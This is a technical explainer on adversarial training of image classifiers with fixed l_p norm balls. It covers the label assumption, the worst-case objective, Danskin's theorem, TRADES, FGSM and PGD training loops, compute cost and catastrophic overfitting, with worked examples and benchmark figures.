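# Adversarial training with fixed norm balls: how it works and when the ball is the wrong threat model

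## Adversarial examples, norm balls and the label assumption

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network's answer changes. Adversarial training, the most studied defence, tries to prevent this by training the network on altered images. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the most damaging alteration within a fixed distance of the original, and the network learns to give the altered image the original label. The set of all images within that distance is a norm ball, and the method usually uses a ball of the same size for every training image.

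Adversarial training makes sense only if the original label is still right for the altered image. If the ball is large enough to include changes that turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a network that still labels the result "cat" has learned a mistake. If the ball is too small, the network is left vulnerable to changes that any person would ignore.

### The discovery in deep networks

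Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They had expected a network that recognizes objects well to tolerate tiny changes to its input, since a tiny change does not normally turn one kind of object into another. To test this they took an image x that the network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

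minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. Solving the problem exactly is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimization routine that balanced the size of the change against the network's loss on the label l.

The search succeeded on every network and sample tested. For AlexNet, an early deep network for the ImageNet photograph collection, the paper shows altered pictures that look like the originals but that the network labelled "ostrich" in every case. The average distortion over 64 examples (the root-mean-square change per pixel value) was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 grey levels out of 255.

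Random noise harms classifiers far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial images that Szegedy and colleagues built against one small digit classifier also fooled a second network of a different size 20.3% of the time, while random noise of larger average size caused that network no errors. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size, and an attacker can find a harmful direction without access to the exact network under attack.

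### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, and "distance" here means distance between such lists. CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most of this research, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck; 10,000 of them form the test set. According to the dataset's page by Krizhevsky, each image takes up 3,072 bytes, with 1,024 each for red, green and blue. Each byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255. A CIFAR-10 image is then a vector x with 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1, and a perturbation δ is a vector of the same length that an attacker adds to it.

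There are several ways to measure the size of δ. Suppose an image has only four values and the attacker changes them by 8, −8, 0 and 4 grey levels.

| Measure | What it takes | In grey levels | On the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | the largest single change | 8 | 0.031 |
| l_2 | the Euclidean length, √(64 + 64 + 0 + 16) | 12 | 0.047 |
| l_1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 20 | 0.078 |
| l_0 | the number of changed values | 3 | 3 |

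The l_0 count is not a true norm, because doubling every change leaves it unchanged. The others are l_p norms for different values of p. The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of inputs x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε under the chosen norm. The radius ε is also called the attacker's budget.

The most common perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 under l_∞, which lets the attacker raise or lower each of the 3,072 colour values by up to 8 grey levels, independently of the others. If every value changes by the full 8 levels, the perturbation has an l_2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the usual l_2 budget of 0.5 on the same dataset. Yet the l_2 ball of radius 0.5 does not fit inside the l_∞ ball, because an attacker can use the whole 0.5 on a single colour value and move it by 127 grey levels. Spread evenly, the same budget moves every value by only about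 2.3 levels. The norm, as well as the radius, therefore determines which changes count as small.

High dimension is also part of the reason such small changes work. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker moves each of n coordinates by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight. The l_∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however large n is, but its effect grows in proportion to n. With 3,072 coordinates and ε = 8/255, the sum shifts by about 96m, whereas changing one coordinate with a weight of average magnitude by ε would shift it by about 0.03m. The paper argues that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur.

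The ball was originally kept small so that the perturbation would be imperceptible, as Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) recall in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. Goodfellow and colleagues justified very small radii by noting that an 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react to one. The radii used in practice are larger and rest on a looser judgement about the data. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.25 because each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink" and people can easily read digits with such changes. The same change, about 64 grey levels, would be visible in a colour photograph.

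### Threat models and accuracy under attack

A radius and a norm are part of a threat model, the statement of what an attacker may do and know. In *RobustBench* (2020), by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights (a "white-box" setting), and may add any perturbation δ from an agreed ball to the input x. The attack succeeds if the model predicts any label for x + δ other than the correct label of x.

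Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies with the original label under a given attack and radius. In a late-2020 copy of the leaderboard on RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at ε = 8/255. For every image that the network classified correctly, the attack found a perturbation in the ball that made the network misclassify it. An adversarially trained network from 2018 classified 8,714 of the 10,000 test images correctly (87.14% clean accuracy) and still classified 4,404 of those correctly under attack (44.04% robust accuracy).

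Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of images that the model classifies correctly at every point in the ball. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard for l_p balls even with a single-layer network. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss perturbations that would fool the model, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the ideal one. Weak attacks have made many defences look more robust than they were.

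Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of the trouble to PGD (projected gradient descent), the most popular attack. PGD climbs the model's loss in small steps while staying inside the ball, and a poorly chosen step size badly weakens it. It also stalls on overconfident models, because when the predicted probability of the correct class is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and gives no direction for the next step. They demonstrated this by dividing the raw outputs of one published CIFAR-10 model by a constant, which changed none of its predictions but made PGD much more effective.

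Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the usual loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

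Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and Hein applied the set to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. They proposed the set as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

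RobustBench, the public leaderboard built around AutoAttack, fixes the budgets at 8/255 under l_∞ and 0.5 under l_2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 under l_∞ for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, give partly random answers, or run an optimization loop on each input, because such designs often defeat the standard attacks without making the model more robust. If another attack lowers a listed model's accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also shows the lower figure. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, 98 of them for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and AutoAttack was still the standard evaluation.

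### Two boundaries

None of these scores involves a person looking at a perturbed image, so they don't distinguish the model boundary from the true boundary. The model boundary is where the classifier's prediction changes, and the true boundary is where the correct answer changes, meaning the answer people would give. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) represents people's answers with a labelling oracle, O, which assigns each input its true label, or a "garbage" label if nobody could say what it shows.

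The distance from an input to the true boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the oracle's answer:

ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that O(x + δ) ≠ O(x).

This distance, like the others in this section, depends on the norm. Its definition here also covers perturbations that make the input unrecognizable. Tramèr and colleagues consider only perturbations that change the input to another proper class, so their distance is at least as large.

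Suppose an input is a single grey value, which people call "light" at 0.5 and above and "dark" below that, while a model's boundary is at 0.55. The model correctly classifies x = 0.6 as light. This input is 0.1 from the true boundary and 0.05 from the model's boundary. With a radius of 0.08, an attacker can reach 0.53, which the model misclassifies as dark. With a radius of 0.12, the attacker can also reach 0.49. The model correctly classifies this value as dark, but a benchmark that keeps the original label counts it as an error. Training at that radius would push the model to classify 0.49 as light.

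### What the label assumption states

Adversarial training avoids this problem by assuming that the radius never reaches so far. Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*, write the assumption out in full. Take any training example x_i with label y_i, and any input x̃ with ‖x̃ − x_i‖ ≤ ε. Then

- the true label of x̃ is y_i; and
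- no training example x_j of a different class satisfies ‖x̃ − x_j‖ ≤ ε.

The shared label requires ε to be smaller than the distance ε*(x_i) for every training example x_i. The same radius applies to the whole dataset, so the example nearest to the true boundary limits ε for all the others, however far from the boundary they are.

Balls around training examples with different labels must not overlap. Two balls of radius ε overlap exactly when their centres are no more than 2ε apart, because the image halfway between the centres then belongs to both. The radius must therefore be less than half the smallest distance between two training examples of different classes. This condition already follows from the assumption that all inputs in a ball share a label, since a ball of cats and a ball of dogs cannot overlap if no input is both. Unlike that assumption, it can be checked from the data alone.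 Passing the check does not show that all inputs in a ball share a label, because the true boundary may run much closer to one example than to the other, or bend towards both.

### Why the assumption was convenient

Tramèr and colleagues note that, at its broadest, an adversarial example is any input designed to make the model and the oracle disagree, f(x) ≠ O(x). This is the definition one would want, but it has proved difficult to work with because using it requires consulting the oracle. In whole grey levels, the l_∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image holds up to 17^3072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits. Even the few that an attack visits are too many to show to people. AutoAttack tries roughly 6,900 candidates for an image that survives all four attacks, with 1,900 coming from the steps of the three gradient-based methods and 5,000 from Square Attack's queries. For the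 4,404 images that survive on the 2018 network, that makes about 30 million candidates, and a person would have to label each one to confirm that the network's unchanged answer was always right.

The label assumption removes the need for a person to label each perturbed input. The program applies the dataset's label for x to every x + δ in the ball, and scores an attack by comparing the model's predicted label with that one. The assumption helps even more in training, because the search for a damaging perturbation needs a label at each step to compute the loss. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues likened adversarial training to active learning, in which a model requests labels for new points, except that "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human.

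A better distance than an l_p norm would make it safer to copy the label of x to nearby inputs. A distance agrees perfectly with the oracle if every input of the same class as x is closer to x than any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had one could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Simple norms are easy to compute and optimize over, but the radius must then be small enough to preserve the label. Croce and colleagues took their radii from earlier literature, on the understanding that the true label "should stay the same" within them for each ordinary input. For handwritten digits, however, Tramèr's group had already found exceptions at commonly used radii.

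## The worst-case training objective

Adversarial training changes one part of the formula that ordinary training minimizes, and the label assumption sits in that part. In both kinds of training, a classifier f_θ has adjustable parameters θ (the weights of a deep network), and a loss function L(f_θ(x), y) scores its output on an input x against the label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest expected loss:

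minimize over θ: E[ L(f_θ(x), y) ].

The expectation E runs over the distribution that the data come from. Nobody has access to that distribution, so in practice an algorithm minimizes the average loss over a finite training set. Adversarial training replaces the loss at x with the highest loss anywhere in the ball around x:

minimize over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most damages the current network, while the trainer uses the outer minimization to look for parameters for which even that perturbation does little damage. The label y stays the same for every δ because the objective assumes that no allowed perturbation changes the correct label.

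A low inner maximum guarantees low loss under every attack in the ball, including attacks nobody has tried. If the highest cross-entropy loss in the ball around x is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the model gives the label y a probability above one half, and so predicts y, at every point in it.

### From uncertain data to norm balls

The worst-case form comes from robust optimization, a branch of mathematics for making decisions with imprecise data. Suppose a planner wants the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints, but has only measurements of the costs and constraints. If the true values differ slightly from the measured ones, the plan that looked best may be expensive or break a constraint. The planner therefore specifies an uncertainty set, which contains all the values considered possible, and picks the plan with the lowest worst-case cost over that set. The set must have limits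 because no plan works for arbitrary errors, and a larger set generally makes the plan more expensive.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, applied this to neural networks. They gave each training example x_i its own uncertainty set U_i, which could be a norm ball around x_i, and proposed minimizing the sum over all examples of the highest loss in U_i. They saw the earlier training method of Goodfellow and colleagues as a variant of this procedure. Their formulation allows a different set for every example, but the method that later became standard doesn't use that freedom. Shaham and colleagues also expected better accuracy on ordinary test data, because they assumed that many test points lie close to training points of the same class.

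The version that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which traces the min-max form back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s. They wanted to state the guarantee first and then train for it, instead of defending against particular attacks. Their guarantee covered l_∞ balls, with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. They wrote that the allowed perturbations for images should capture perceptual similarity, and left better notions of similarity than the l_∞ ball to future research. They also pointed out that a radius above 0.5 is certainly too large, because an attacker could then turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the network would have to give that one grey image every label at once.

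### Solving the linear case

For deep networks the inner maximum has no formula, but for a linear classifier it does. Let there be two classes, +1 and −1, and let the model compute a weighted sum w·x and predict the class with the same sign. The margin of an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. After a perturbation the margin becomes

y(w·(x + δ)) = y(w·x) + y(w·δ),

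and only the last term depends on the attacker. Under l_∞ the attacker can treat each coordinate separately. Coordinate j contributes y w_j δ_j, which can be no lower than −ε|w_j|, and the attacker reaches that value by moving the coordinate by the full ε against its weight. Added up over all coordinates, the loss of margin is ε‖w‖₁.

Under l_2 the best perturbation points straight against the weight vector and costs ε‖w‖₂. Under l_1 the attacker spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight, at a cost of ε times that weight. Hölder's inequality covers every case:

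worst margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The l_q norm is the dual of the l_p norm when 1/p + 1/q = 1. If 1/∞ is counted as zero, the l_∞ and l_1 norms are dual to each other. The formula ignores the limits on pixel values, and those limits can only weaken the attacker.

Take w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) and y = +1. The margin is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2, and ‖w‖₁ is 3.5. At ε = 0.1 the worst l_∞ perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which moves x to (0.5, 0.3, 0.3) and lowers the margin to 0.85. At ε = 0.4 the margin falls to −0.2 and the prediction is wrong. The other norms give the attacker less room at the same radius:

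| Perturbation norm | Dual norm of w | Worst margin, ε = 0.1 | Worst margin, ε = 0.4 | Radius at which the margin reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 3.5 | 0.85 | −0.20 | 0.34 |
| l_2 | 2.29 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| l_1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The last column is the margin divided by ‖w‖_q, which is the distance from x to the model boundary in the chosen norm. An example stays correctly classified under every attack of radius ε exactly when this distance is greater than ε. So adversarial training pushes the model boundary at least ε away from every training example, even if the true boundary is closer.

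Under l_∞, the formula gives the growth with dimension that Goodfellow and colleagues described. If a linear model of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the worst perturbation at ε = 8/255 shifts the margin by about 0.96. If the attacker still moves every value by 8 grey levels but picks each sign at random, most of the shifts cancel and the typical change is about 0.017. The two perturbations have the same l_∞ and l_2 norms, but their effects differ by a factor of the square root of the number of coordinates, here about 55. This is why random noise harmed the early networks so little while adversarial changes of the same size or smaller broke them.

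The formula also turns the adversarial objective into something close to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The logistic loss, which is the two-class form of cross-entropy, equals ln(1 + e^(−margin)), and it rises whenever the margin falls. The worst loss is therefore the loss at the worst margin,

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)),

under l_∞. Shaham and colleagues recall a similar equivalence for least-squares regression, where protecting against errors in the data matrix amounts to adding a multiple of ‖w‖₂ to the ordinary error. In classification the penalty sits inside the loss, so its effect depends on the example. The margin in the worked example drops by 0.35 at ε = 0.1, which raises the loss from 0.26 to 0.36. An example with a margin of 6 would suffer the same drop, but its loss would rise by only about 0.001. The examples near the model boundary do most of the work.

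### Which linear boundary training finds

If some linear boundary classifies every ball correctly, many others usually do too, and the optimization algorithm determines which one training finds. In ordinary training on separable data, gradient descent makes the weights grow without bound, while their direction converges to the one that maximizes the margin of the nearest example. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove the corresponding result for adversarial logistic regression under l_∞: the direction converges to the unit-length w that maximizes the smallest worst-case margin, y_i(w·x_i) − ε‖w‖₁, over the training examples. Their proof covers any constant step size, whereas earlier proofs covered only step sizes that shrink exponentially as the dimension grows.

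For l_2 balls, ordinary and adversarial training would give the same direction, because every w of unit length has the same penalty ε. Under l_∞, the penalty depends on how w spreads its weight, so the two directions can differ. One dataset in the paper has two examples of class +1, at (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), with a radius of 0.25 and a boundary that must pass through the origin. Ordinary training ends with w = (0.89, 0.45), which uses both coordinates and has a smallest margin of 0.56. Adversarial training ends with w = (1, 0), because the attacker can reduce the second coordinate of the first example to zero, so any positive weight there gains nothing on that example. The smallest worst-case margin rises from 0.224 to 0.25, and the smallest clean margin falls from 0.56 to 0.50. Whether that is a good exchange depends on whether a change of 0.25 in the second coordinate leaves the label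 unchanged.

The gap between the current direction and the final one shrinks slowly, at a rate of ln ln t / ln t after t steps, and no faster on this dataset. That expression still equals about 0.19 after a million steps. The loss also behaves worse than in ordinary training. It falls towards zero on any single separable dataset, but Feng and Paudice show that for any radius and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which it stays above a fixed positive level throughout.

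All of this assumes a linear model and robust separability, meaning that a linear boundary can separate every ball of one class from every ball of the other with the original labels. Pagliardini and colleagues note that gradient descent need not find the widest margin for a nonlinear model, even in ordinary training.

### The gradient of a maximum

Training a deep network on the worst-case loss requires the gradient of that loss with respect to θ, but the worst perturbation changes with θ. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which the gradient can be computed as if that perturbation were fixed.

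Write g(θ, δ) for the loss at x + δ and φ(θ) for its maximum over the ball. Suppose that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, as a norm ball is, and that g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*),

with δ* held fixed on the right. After a tiny change in θ the attacker could improve on δ* slightly, but the improvement is too small to affect the gradient. So the trainer may find the worst perturbation, treat x + δ* as an ordinary training example with label y, and take an ordinary gradient step. The linear example confirms it. Differentiating the worst margin w·x − 0.1‖w‖₁ with respect to w gives (0.6 − 0.1, 0.2 + 0.1, 0.4 − 0.1) = (0.5, 0.3, 0.3), which is exactly the perturbed input.

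The theorem justifies taking a small step and then having the attacker search again, but not fitting the model completely to one fixed set of perturbed examples. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the attacker and classifier take turns making their best reply to each other, the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier. For example, suppose a single weak feature has value 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with ε = 0.2. The attacker swaps the two values, so the retrained classifier reverses the sign of its weight. The attacker then pushes the other way, and the classifier reverses the sign again. A weight of zero would end the cycle, but neither side's best reply leads there.

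Deep networks violate the conditions of the theorem in three ways.

Their loss is not smooth, because common components such as the ReLU (which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged) have kinks. Mądry and colleagues treated this as harmless in practice, since the kinks make up a vanishingly small part of the parameter space. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a general version of the theorem that covers non-smooth functions.

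That version still requires a perturbation that attains the maximum, which is the more serious problem because the usual search method, PGD, may stop at a local maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives a case in which the gradient at a wrong solution is zero, so training cannot proceed. Mądry and colleagues had already argued that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so the step still reduces the loss for an attacker confined to that set. This is correct, but it is a weaker guarantee than the one the objective is meant to provide. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies on the method's good results.

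The maximum may also not be unique. Mądry and colleagues claimed in a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Cevher, a co-author, gives a simpler one in his lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximizer, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step in the opposite direction raises |θ|.

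In that example, θ = 0 was already the best value, so the mistake matters little. With a second parameter, it can raise the worst-case loss. Let the loss be a + 2bδ, whose maximum is a + 2|b|. At b = 0 all perturbations tie, and δ = 1 gives the gradient (1, 2). A step of size t against this gradient changes a by −t and b by −2t, so the worst-case loss rises by 3t however small the step. Averaging the gradients for δ = 1 and δ = −1 gives (1, 0), and a step against that average lowers the loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the theorem in a form that shows why. When the loss is convex in the parameters, the valid subgradients (the generalization of gradients to functions with kinks) are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the maximizers. The method of Latorre and colleagues likewise combines the gradients from several adversarial examples of the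 same input.

It is less clear how often ties occur in real networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around each of several images and found local maxima that lay far apart but had very similar losses. One run of the attack therefore does about as well as another. The result also casts doubt on whether the worst-case example is unique, although similar losses are not exact ties. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the combined gradients raised robustness faster in early training and made it more stable. Yet Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary PGD training still does better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalization (a standard rescaling of internal values), and that current theory cannot explain why. The case for taking the gradient at a single adversarial example is therefore mainly empirical. When Mądry and colleagues did so, the adversarial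 training loss fell steadily.

### TRADES and the split of robust error

The objective minimizes a loss, but people care about the number of errors. With two classes and a logistic loss, the perturbation with the highest loss is also the one most likely to cause an error. Cevher points out that this may not hold with more classes. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The first has the higher cross-entropy loss (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second makes the model misclassify the image.

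Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the errors themselves. An attack succeeds on an example either because the model misclassifies it already, or because the model classifies it correctly but the model boundary passes within ε. Hence

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The 2018 network has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, so its robust error is 55.96%. This consists of 12.86 points of clean error and 43.10 points of boundary error that the attack found. Most of the network's failures under attack are therefore on images that it normally classifies correctly.

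Counts of errors have no useful gradients, so Zhang and colleagues replaced each part with a smooth loss, using an upper bound on robust error that they proved to be tight in the worst case. The resulting method, TRADES, solves

minimize over θ: E[ L(f_θ(x), y) + (1/λ) max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x), f_θ(x + δ)) ].

The label y appears only in the term for clean accuracy. The other term penalizes any difference between the model's outputs at x + δ and at x, so it can also use unlabelled images. *THAT* (2021) argues that this comparison can go wrong when there are very many classes, because classes with almost no probability come to dominate it.

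The factor 1/λ sets how much weight stability receives. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255) and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by about 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 5. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the digits are easier to classify.

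To show that such a trade-off can be unavoidable, Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset of numbers between 0 and 1 whose true label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a clean error of 0% and a robust error of 100%. One that always answers "positive" has 50% on both, so it is better by robust error, and TRADES moves towards it as 1/λ grows. But every number in this dataset lies within ε of numbers with the opposite true label, so robust error counts the perfect classifier's correct changes of answer as failures. The example therefore demonstrates a conflict between accuracy and a ball that is too large. TRADES still has this conflict even though its second term omits y, because the model's output at x replaces the label and the term penalizes every change of answer within the ball, including the correct ones.

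## How each training step finds and uses a perturbation

Danskin's theorem lets the trainer take the weight gradient at a single worst perturbation, but the trainer has to find that perturbation first. The search runs separately for every image in every batch, and it starts over each time an image is reused because the weights have changed. This search takes most of the computing time in adversarial training. If it misses the harmful perturbations, the network trains on harmless ones.

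### One gradient step: FGSM

The cheapest search takes a single step. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f_θ(x), y) + g·δ, where g = ∇_x L(f_θ(x), y).

The vector g has one entry for each colour value of the image, equal to the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Maximizing g·δ over the ball is the linear problem solved earlier, so under l_∞ the attacker again moves every coordinate by the full ε in the harmful direction:

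x_adv = x + ε · sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The trainer then clips any colour value that has left the range from 0 to 1. As Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, point out, FGSM solves the linearized problem exactly, so it goes wrong only where the loss isn't linear. They also give the single-step perturbation for other norms:

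δ_j = ε · sign(g_j) · (|g_j| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

At p = 2 this is a step of length ε along the gradient. As p grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches FGSM. For the gradient g = (3, −4, 0.01) and ε = 1, the l_2 step is (0.6, −0.8, 0.002), while the l_∞ step is (1, −1, 1). FGSM moves the third coordinate as far as the others even though that coordinate barely affects the loss, which may be part of why single-step training sometimes collapses.

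### Repeated steps: PGD

The loss of a deep network curves, so the best direction at x may be a poor one by the time the attacker has moved a distance ε. Projected gradient descent takes several shorter steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each:

δ_(t+1) = clip(δ_t + α · sign(∇_x L(f_θ(x + δ_t), y)), −ε, ε).

Clipping sets any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε, which gives the nearest point in the l_∞ ball. Under l_2, the trainer instead scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. The search usually starts at a random point in the ball.

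Suppose ε is 8 grey levels and α is 2. A colour value of 100 gets a random offset of +3, so the search starts at 103. If raising the value increases the loss, the offset goes to 5 and then to 7. The next step takes it to 9, outside the ball, and clipping brings it back to 8. The value stays at 108 as long as the gradient remains positive, and drops to 106 if the sign changes. A colour value of 250 with the same initial offset starts at 253 and can rise only to 255, the largest valid value.

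In full, the training loop is:

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        δ ← random values, each uniform between −ε and ε
        repeat K times:
            g ← gradient of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) with respect to the input
            δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
            δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)              # back to the ball
            δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x       # valid pixel values
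        h ← gradient of the mean batch loss at x + δ with respect to θ
        θ ← θ − (learning rate) · h
```

Each image in the batch gets its own perturbation δ, but all images share the same radius ε. The search for δ and the weight update both use the original label y. If the ball around an image crosses the true class boundary, y is wrong for the points beyond it. A network that classifies those points correctly has a high loss on them when y is the label, so the search, which tries to increase the loss, can move directly toward them.

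### What a training step costs

Ten steps of 2/255 with a radius of 8/255 is a common recipe for CIFAR-10. The ball is 16 grey levels wide in each coordinate and ten steps cover 20, so the search can get from any starting point to any corner. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used this recipe with the TRADES loss and worked out its cost. Their unit is one forward pass, in which the network computes its output for a batch. A backward pass that computes gradients for the weights costs about two units, so an ordinary training step costs three. The adversarial step adds up as follows:

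- 20 units for the search, because each of the ten steps needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass costs only one unit when it computes gradients for the image alone;
- 1 unit for the output on the unperturbed images, which the TRADES search needs for comparison;
- 2 units for the outputs on the perturbed and unperturbed images in the loss;
- 4 units for the backward pass through both.

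The total is 27 units, nine times as many as an ordinary step. By the same count, the plain worst-case loss with ten steps takes 23 units (7.7 times), and FGSM training takes 5 (1.7 times).

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, also saves computation by using one backward pass to get the gradients for the perturbation and the weights. The trainer processes the same batch several times in a row, updating both each time. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) ran it with eight repeats for 10 epochs, which amounts to 80 forward passes over the dataset. Ten-step PGD training for 30 epochs needs 330. The free method reached a robust accuracy of 42.23% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.15% for ten-step PGD with the same network design.

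### Catastrophic overfitting

Since FGSM training costs less than a quarter as much as ten-step PGD training, it would be the obvious choice if it worked reliably. Often it doesn't. Robust accuracy rises for several epochs and then, usually within a single epoch, falls to almost zero under any multi-step attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter drew attention to this failure in 2020, and the literature calls it catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues' results for one network design (PreActResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show how misleading it can be:

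| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 10-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.94% | 6.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 83.80% | 69.65% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 82.61% | 53.32% | 47.16% | 42.48% |
| 2-step PGD | 83.78% | 53.33% | 46.86% | 42.30% |
| 10-step PGD | 79.37% | 54.38% | 50.60% | 46.15% |

The FGSM-trained network is as vulnerable to PGD as a network with ordinary training, and its clean accuracy is nine points lower. A test that used only FGSM attacks would rank it as the most robust of the five networks.

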